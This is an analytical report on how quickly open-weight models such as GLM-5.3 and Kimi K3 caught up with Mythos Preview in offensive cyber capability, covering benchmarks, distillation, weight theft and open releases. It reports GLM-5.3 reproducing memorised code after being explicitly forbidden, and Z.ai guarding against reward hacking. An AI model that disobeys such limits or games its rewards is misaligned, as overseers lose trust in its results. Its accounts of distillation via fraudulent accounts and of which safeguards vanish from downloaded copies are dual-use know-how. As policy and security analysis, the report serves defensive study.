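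Automatic practice works only if the rewards are accurate. A separate grading agent, which had not seen the reference solution, checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Z.ai counted the grader's verdicts only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. The company also looked for ways the model could collect rewards without doing the work.

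DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 with data and environments that rewarded it for finding security flaws. The model's improvement at building exploits went beyond what the company intended. It more than doubled its predecessor's scores on Z.ai's own exploit tests, though it remained well behind the American leaders. GLM-5.3 is therefore weaker evidence than Mythos Preview that hacking skill follows from general coding ability, but it does suggest that training a model to find flaws, which a defender would want, can also make it better at exploiting them.

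Followers that catch up through post-training are harder to anticipate. A new base model requires a large training run, which outsiders may hear about, while post-training can change an existing model's capabilities between one release and the next. Developers with modest budgets can also start from someone else's open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, so the next improvement need not come from Z.ai, its original developer.

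Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, and "post-training" can include training on the output of another company's model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that American agencies allege Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026 to develop its models' reasoning. If so, some of the gains that Z.ai credits to post-training may have come from American models.

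### Training on a leader's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. Such a company sends the competitor's model many requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the competitor's model to create practice tasks or grade attempts at them, so distillation can contribute to the kind of post-training that Z.ai used.

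In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The companies concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

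OpenAI had made a similar complaint that month, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges with its models between 22 April and 5 June, and that the campaign would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" cyber capabilities sooner. Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview at the time, so the exchanges presumably came from weaker models. They could speed up general progress in coding, but they could not be used to directly copy Mythos Preview's knowledge of exploits.

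The US government sided with the companies. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate campaigns to extract the capabilities of American models. He wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to Asia Times. He added that distillation lets its users remove security measures from the new model, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

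A day later, Noah Lebovic replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that Kratsios's description had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently. He had tested models on ten private scenarios built from vulnerabilities that he and his colleagues had discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled GLM-5.1. Because the vulnerabilities were not public, the models could not simply have learned the answers.

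Lebovic's result is a good counterexample to the idea that distilled models only look strong on well-known benchmarks. But it covers only ten scenarios, and he does not claim that they represent everything a model can do. He also found that the newest American models at the time, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM-5.1. The result also does not show how much distillation contributed. GLM-5.1 may have copied a great deal from Opus and then improved through practice, or it may have learned little from Opus. Telling these apart would require training the same model with and without the American models' outputs and comparing the results.

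American officials have become more confident that Chinese developers rely on distillation to catch up than the published evidence warrants. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued in September, lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that the Chinese government probably knows about it. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Counting a company's exchanges with a U.S. model measures how heavily the company queried it, which is a poor guide to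 how much the company's own model learned.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, presented the accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to hold China back. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic doesn't dispute that the technique is common. It objects to fraudulent accounts and broken terms, so Tian's point is not a rebuttal. Still, Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and the accusation supports restrictions on chip sales that Anthropic already favoured.

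Distillation may be less useful for copying exploit skill than for copying general coding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why a Moonshot model did well on general benchmarks but much worse at building exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so a company collecting Claude's answers would get few examples of them. If that is right, safeguards against misuse also slow the spread of the skill. GLM-5.3's progress suggests that this protection may be temporary, since a model that practises on its own can improve without another model's examples.

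A leader's safeguards do not automatically pass to a distilled model, so the follower would have to add its own. Anthropic thinks followers are unlikely to do so, but Z.ai says it gave GLM-5.3 safeguards that reject malicious requests.

### Published methods and proof that it can be done

Followers also learn from what other developers publish, such as the GLM-5 team's public report on its whole training process. The leaders, however, have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy may delay followers, but the leaders' methods still spread, mainly through leaks, employees who change companies, and researchers who make the same discoveries independently.

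By announcing a result, a leader also reveals that it can be achieved. Before April 2026, a company considering a large investment in automated hacking had to allow for the risk that it would fail. Forecast International's *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* calls Mythos Preview an "existence proof" that also reduces the number of approaches a follower must explore. Anthropic could hardly have avoided revealing this, because it could not recruit more than 40 organisations to repair their software without telling them why.

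In an early test, the security company AISLE tried smaller open models on flaws that Mythos Preview had already found. Eight of them recovered much of its analysis of a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and one recovered the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Vincent Carchidi of Forecast International considers the comparison somewhat misleading, because Mythos Preview had already done the hard work of narrowing the search. The test is weak evidence about whether small models could have found the flaws unaided, but it suggests that attackers may not need a leading model to understand a flaw once it is public, which makes delays in installing patches more dangerous.

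### Stolen weights

Theft could nearly eliminate the delay. Someone who copied the weights of a Mythos-level model would have its cyber capabilities as soon as they could run it, without the original developer's classifiers and monitoring. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. If the thief kept quiet, defenders would not know their head start had ended.

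The ratio r has almost no effect on theft, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. A thief with few chips could still run fewer copies and search less software at once, and a stolen model wouldn't keep improving unless the thief could also train it. The US government treats the danger as serious. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed military and intelligence agencies to protect leading models from theft by foreign adversaries.

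### What could lengthen the delay

A shortage of chips slows a follower by raising r, but the added delay depends on g. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's computing instead of a fifth, the delay grows by more than seven months when g is 3, but by only two months when g is 60. Preventing a follower's computing from growing also adds more delay when g is low. With r = 5, a follower whose computing stays flat takes about three months longer than one that doubles its computing every year if g is 6, and less than one month longer if g is 60. Chip supply therefore matters most if the lower estimates of progress are right.

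Chips matter for the other routes too. A model practising in simulated workspaces has to make many attempts, each of which uses computing power, so a chip shortage would slow the kind of post-training that produced GLM-5.3. Anthropic argues that distillation also needs advanced chips, and IAPS says in *AI Distillation Attacks* that American policy should address this connection. The follower needs chips to train on the answers it collects, but the leader's data centres produce those answers, which saves the follower some computing power.

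It is also uncertain how short of chips the followers are. Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite American export controls, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek's early success with comparatively little computing led many people to doubt that the controls worked. Anthropic replies that such success depended partly on distillation. The American agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. If they are right, some of the apparent fall in training costs comes from followers using the leaders' work without counting it. Epoch AI left distilled models out of its estimate of g to avoid a related distortion.

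Leaders can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, looking for coordinated accounts and changing their models' answers to make them less useful for training. Anthropic says it is working on all three and wants to avoid making answers worse for customers, which the third could do. Keeping a model off the market is more effective, since a follower cannot distil a model it cannot query. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders some protection from imitators as well as from direct misuse. That protection weakened when the company released Fable 5, which Kratsios has since accused Moonshot of distilling.

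A leader does not give defenders more time to prepare for Mythos-level attacks just by moving faster. It may build an even better model that defenders find useful, but followers keep progressing towards Mythos-level capability. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders might eventually use their own models to speed up research into chips and training methods, which would widen their advantage. If those methods then spread, g would rise and the followers would reach Mythos-level capability sooner.

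## How far behind are they in offensive cyber capability?

Estimates of the delay based on training costs range from less than 4 months to 28 months. Testing the models gives a much narrower range. In 2026, several organisations gave the same hacking tasks to the leaders' older models and the followers' newer ones, and most of their estimates put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind. The organisations disagree about whether any of those open-weight models has caught up with Mythos Preview.

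### How testers turn scores into months

A tester chooses a set of tasks, runs closed-weight models from the past year or two on them, and records each model's score and release date. It then runs a new open-weight model on the same tasks and looks for the closed model with a similar score. The time between the two release dates is the lag. If S(t) is the best score of any closed model available by date t, and an open model that comes out on date T scores s, then

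L = T − t*, where t* is the earliest date on which S(t*) ≥ s.

Suppose closed models scored 40% in November and 60% in February, and an open model scores 50% in June. The formula gives a lag of four months, because a closed model first scored at least 50% in February. Someone who thought the November model was the closer match would say seven months. Leading models come out every few months, so estimates of this kind can't be much more precise than to within a few months.

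A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. Testers often measure ability by a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a human expert's work) that a model completes at a set success rate. If the leaders' horizon doubles every D months, they can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as those a follower L months behind can handle. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put D at 4.7 months for cyber tasks in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the leaders can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If the leaders speed up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grows.

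Defenders' head start over Mythos-level attackers is the time between Mythos Preview's announcement and the first model elsewhere that equals it. This would be about the same as the lag if the leaders improved smoothly, but Mythos Preview was a jump in capability. A follower could stay five months behind the earlier models and still need a year to match Mythos Preview.

### GLM-5.2 in June

AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. The tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* included 70 narrow tasks, each exercising a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each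 model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In similar internal tests by AISI, open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

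AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

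AISI gives the range less weight than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. When a run stalls, AISI also cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The distinction matters for forecasting because a model that lost track might improve a lot with better software for planning and keeping notes.

The American government's testers at CAISI independently reached nearly the same result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several cyber benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, which put it four months behind. In overall ability it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which put it six months behind.

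A four-month lag in hacking still left a large gap with the best models. CAISI also gave the models capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. GLM-5.2 solved 39%, compared with 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5.

Two smaller tests from the spring gave gaps on either side of these figures. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In Lebovic's private scenarios, GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 only about two months after Opus 4.6 was released.

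### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported a week later that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the leading American models. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

The institutes did not express this gap in months. In AISI's April tests, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. K3 was therefore about level with Opus 4.6, a model from February, so its lag on this range was roughly five months.

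K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, with three out of ten, and a later version managed six. K3 caught up in 100 days if a single completion counts as a match, but one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is a better guide, and K3 was clearly behind on that measure.

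The difference was larger on ExploitBench, the benchmark built from 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit in stages, first for reaching the flawed code and crashing the program, then for reading and changing the program's memory and taking over the order in which it executes instructions. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

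K3 never reached that last stage in 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it in 20 on average. It could complete some of the earlier stages, which would help a skilled attacker do the rest, but it could not replace one. The institutes based their estimate of K3's general hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. That estimate is therefore less certain than the ones for other models.

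### GLM-5.3 in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, Axios reported. That score put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, the version of Mythos with safeguards.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models across its cyber benchmarks (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The comparison included American models available only to vetted users. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, so its lag behind the models an ordinary customer could buy may have been shorter.

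Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

Those counts are too close to show which model is better. Even if every attempt were independent, they would fit anything from a six-point advantage for Mythos Preview to a three-point advantage for GLM-5.3. Attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is wider.

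An internal Anthropic benchmark tests whether a model can take complete control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 succeeded on any. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports scores of 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With so few successes, the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little. The gap between GLM-5.3 and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, is more informative, because a model that could hardly do such tasks would be unlikely to succeed on four.

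Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. Over about a day, with less than an hour of human attention, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. This is close to what Mythos Preview was famous for, although one successful session does not show how often the model would succeed.

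Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, was less impressed. It put GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the 13 at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

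The best closed models were already more capable by then. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in another Irregular assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The scenarios were not identical, so the scores do not give an exact ratio, but the difference is too large for the choice of scenarios alone to explain.

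Two more results came out in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on the organization's cyber index, which combines many tests into one score. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This finding agrees with Z.ai's own account of a doubling and comes from a government with no stake in the company, but it measures improvement over GLM-5.2, not the gap to the leading models.

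| Tester, 2026 | Open-weight model | Test | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebovic, April | GLM-5.1 | 10 private scenarios | Beat Opus 4.6 | About 2 months or less* |
| Lyptus Research | Several | 291 tasks | Behind closed models | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 32-step range | Level with Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
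| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | Level with Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | 32-step range | Step 17; US leaders 28.5 | About 5 months* |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench, full code execution | 0 of 41; US leaders 20 | Not given |
| Z.ai, August | GLM-5.3 | CyberGym | 84.5%, ahead of Fable 5 | None on this test |
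| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Several cyber benchmarks | Best open-weight model | About 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, September | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410; Mythos Preview 56 | Not given |
| Irregular, October | GLM-5.3 | 13 multi-stage attacks | 3 completed | About 8 months* |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Index of many tests | Best open-weight model | 6–7 months |
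| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | GLM-5.3 | Exploit development | Over twice GLM-5.2 | Not given |

*Calculated here from release dates; the testers did not state a lag.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because CAISI and Anthropic measure different things on ExploitBench. CAISI reports the share of available stages that a model reached, on a 16-stage scale, while Anthropic reports the share of attempts that ended in a complete exploit. Mythos Preview scores 57% by CAISI's measure and 14% by Anthropic's.

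CAISI's scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's counts of complete exploits, because CAISI gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% with CAISI without producing a complete exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21% with CAISI and GLM-5.3 scored 12% with Anthropic, but this doesn't show that the newer model is worse. Counts of complete exploits can also differ for reasons other than skill. The joint British and American test's 20 out of 41 is an average over several leading models, while Anthropic measured 56 out of 410 for Mythos Preview in a different set-up.

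CAISI's own scores for the same model also vary. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in its early July assessment, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the Kimi K3 report two weeks later. The standard error covers chance variation within one set of runs, and small changes in how a tester runs a model can apparently affect the score more.

#### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Followers seem closest to the leaders at finding flaws. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, and GLM-5.1 did very well in Lebovic's scenarios, which involved finding known flaws again as well as exploiting them. Kimi K3, however, could not produce complete exploits on ExploitBench in July. In April, Stamos predicted that open-weight models would match the leaders at finding bugs within about six months. If CyberGym is a fair test, they did so in four. A model that can find flaws but not exploit them is more useful for repairing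 software than for attacking it, but GLM-5.3's exploit results suggest that open-weight models were limited in this way for only a short time.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 lagged further behind on multi-stage network attacks, which require patience and planning over many hours. Their lags there were about seven and eight months. A single number for "cyber capability" averages over these skills, so it depends on how many tasks of each kind the tester included. This may be why CAISI and Epoch AI, which both combine many tests, estimate lags of four months and 6 to 7 months for the same model. CAISI also included restricted American models, but that cannot explain its shorter estimate, because adding strong models to the leaders' side can only lengthen a lag.

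CAISI and Epoch AI also disagree about whether followers are closer to the leaders in hacking than in general capability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer in hacking. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models were four months behind in general capability, and its later hacking figure suggests that they are further behind in hacking.

#### How much effort the tester allows

A model can try more ideas when it is allowed more tokens. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. AISI has said that its limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what recent models can do, and that the newest models benefit most from a higher one (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A tight limit could therefore make followers look closer to the newest leaders than they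 are. However, GLM-5.2's closest matches were the same closed models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, so the tighter limit did not distort that estimate.

Elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, probably biases the results the other way. AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that using a prompt recommended by Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 10%. An attacker who downloads a model can take as long as he likes to find a better set-up, and can also train the model further on hacking. The lag on release day is therefore an upper limit in one sense, because others can improve an open-weight model after its release.

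CAISI turned off the American models' safeguard classifiers to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the classifiers on. The published lags therefore compare GLM-5.3 with models that an unvetted attacker cannot easily use. For such an attacker, an open-weight model could be the most capable hacking tool available even while it is months behind.

#### Remembered answers

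Some of GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws came from memory. Irregular had inserted flaws into open-source programs for the model to find. The model had seen many of these programs in training, so it could reconstruct the original code and notice what had changed. A review of the transcripts found that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Sometimes this code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. In separate tests, the model reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden it.

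Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memory inflates their scores as well and does not necessarily shorten the measured lag. But it may favour followers, because measuring the lag means comparing a follower's new model with a leader's older one, and the new model may have trained on later data. If researchers publicly discussed a flaw in the months between, only the new model could have that discussion in its training data.

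Private tests avoid some of this. *How far behind are open models* compared general ability on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. CAISI found something similar in programming. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on a private CAISI test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. If hacking followed the same pattern, the true lag would be closer to Epoch AI's figure than to CAISI's, but Lebovic's private scenarios suggest the opposite.

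#### Networks that do not fight back

The Last Ones range has no security team, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and its designers built in a route to the end. UK AISI / CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody has given it a way in. These conditions limit what the scores show about danger, but they affect the lag less, because the closed models were tested on the same network. The lag would change if the leading models were also better at staying hidden, which the range doesn't test.

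#### Who gains from which number

Z.ai and Anthropic have few other interests in common, but both benefit if the lag looks short. Z.ai wants customers to think its model is nearly as good as the American ones. Anthropic is asking governments to test powerful open-weight models independently, including the successors of GLM-5.3, and a short lag strengthens its case. But it was also bad marketing for Anthropic to admit that a free model had nearly equalled one it considered too dangerous to sell.

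I would put most weight on the estimates from CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI, and treat the lag as 4 to 7 months. CAISI and AISI are government institutes with no products to sell. CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI's, so there is no sign that American rivalry with China biased it. Defenders planning their repairs should assume a lag of four months, because an attacker can choose the tasks at which the open model is best.

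### What an attempt costs

Followers' models are less capable but often much cheaper to run. AISI calculated that a full run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the real cost of running an open-weight model depends on who hosts it.

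A low price can partly make up for a lower success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. An attacker could make about 70 range runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

Repetition achieves nothing, however, if p is zero, as it may be for V4-Pro on the later steps of the range. It also works much better for building exploits than for breaking into networks. An attacker can test an exploit on his own computer as often as he likes, but every failed attempt on a company's network risks detection.

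A working exploit now costs little enough that many individuals could afford one. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws. It combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 build exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, at about $1,000 each. The cost depends heavily on the target and on how much the model has to work out for itself. Neither figure includes the salary of someone with the expertise to direct the model.

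### Did Anthropic's forecast come true?

Anthropic's forecast of 2 June gave a range of 6 to 12 months, or December 2026 to June 2027. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 73 days after the forecast, and 129 days (a little over four months) after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. Z.ai released the weights two weeks after announcing the model.

Whether GLM-5.3 belongs to the same class depends on the test. Its scores appear to match Mythos Preview's at turning known flaws in Chrome's engine into complete exploits, and it came close on Anthropic's internal benchmark. It also found new flaws and exploited them with little human help, which is what Mythos-level capability means, but the evidence for this is a few sessions run by Anthropic.

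CAISI's four-month estimate is also consistent with GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview, since four months before 14 August is mid-April, about a week after Mythos Preview appeared. But CAISI's July report on Kimi K3 plotted the leading American models as a trend line, and AISI found Mythos Preview well above the earlier trend. If CAISI measured the four months against a similar trend line, GLM-5.3 could match the trend for April and still be less capable than Mythos Preview.

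The model did not match Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Counting back 6 to 7 months from the announcement gives January or February, when Mythos Preview was not yet public and the best closed models were from Opus 4.6's generation. Irregular's simulated attacks also suggest an earlier level of capability, though the company compared the model with GPT-5.2 and not directly with Mythos Preview.

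One follower appears to have reached Mythos Preview's level at building exploits much earlier than Anthropic predicted, but had probably not reached it across the whole range of hacking skills. The early arrival still matters for Anthropic's purposes because exploits worried it most. However, Anthropic is judging its own forecast, and an independent test of both models on the same private tasks would be better evidence than its 410 attempts.

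GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview but still trailed the leading models. By the time most testers had finished with it, OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, which was far ahead in Irregular's results. Anyone who can run GLM-5.3 may now be able to find and exploit the flaws that Mythos Preview could in April. The lag still protects flaws that only the newest models can find, for at least a few months.

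Anthropic also forecast that many companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview by June 2027. OpenAI had one almost immediately. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5, also released in April, beat Mythos Preview at capture-the-flag challenges but scored 41% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI is a leading developer that restricts its most capable cyber models, so its success is weak evidence about what careless developers can do. Among open-weight developers, only Z.ai can plausibly claim to have a comparable model so far. Its GLM-5.3 scored 4% on the internal benchmark, where Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero.

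## What happens when a capable model is released with weak safeguards?

Even if Z.ai is the only open-weight developer with a model comparable to Mythos Preview, defenders are not much safer, because one open-weight release makes such a model available to every attacker, however well other developers guard theirs.

### Why one release is enough

Suppose that n developers have a dangerous model, and each independently publishes its weights with probability p. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one publishes is

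1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing a capable model with weak safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. To keep the overall chance at 10% with ten developers, each would have to reduce its own chance to about 1%.

Real developers differ in how cautious they are, and the least cautious one has the most influence on the chance of a release. If nine developers would each publish with a probability of 1% and a tenth with a probability of 50%, the chance that at least one publishes is 54%. Making the nine perfectly careful would lower that only to 50%, but making the tenth as careful as the nine are now would lower it to about 10%.

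Even well-meaning developers can produce this outcome. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a step that affects the whole group, and each will do so if they estimate, with some error, that its value is positive. Even if most members correctly judge that the step would do harm, a member who overestimates its value may take it, and this is more likely in a larger group.

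Suppose the members' errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the step's true value is 1.28σ below zero, each member has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, which is the p used above. If it is only 1σ below zero, p rises to 16%, and the chance that at least one of ten members acts rises to 82%. The curse is therefore worst when the harm is small compared with people's uncertainty about it. This may well be true of open-weight releases, since informed people disagree about whether they help or hurt security. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members defer to the group, for example by sharing their evidence before anyone acts.

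None of this proves that publishing weights is harmful. If Z.ai is right that open models help defenders more than attackers, then by the same arithmetic a good outcome is more likely.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. Developers read the same test results, and developers in the same country obey the same laws. If ten developers always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 10%, the same as for one developer. But the first release also makes further releases more likely, because rivals have less reason to hold back once attackers have a similar model and customers can get it free.

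The number of decisions about publishing weights also grows over time, because cheaper training brings in new developers and existing ones decide again with every model. A developer that completes four models a year and has a 10% chance of publishing each one has a 34% chance of publishing at least one that year. The 10% figure is far too low for Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral, which routinely publish weights. For these companies, it is more useful to ask when they will publish and what protection will remain afterwards.

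### Which safeguards survive a download

CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which the developer trains into the weights, from system-level safeguards, which the developer operates outside the model. People who download the model get only the model-level safeguards.

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Active | Active until someone alters the weights |
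| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | Active | Absent unless the user adds them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Active | Absent |
| Identity checks for sensitive functions | Active | Absent |
| Later improvements | Reach every customer | Reach only users who choose to update |
| Licence terms | The developer can cut off violators | The developer can only sue |

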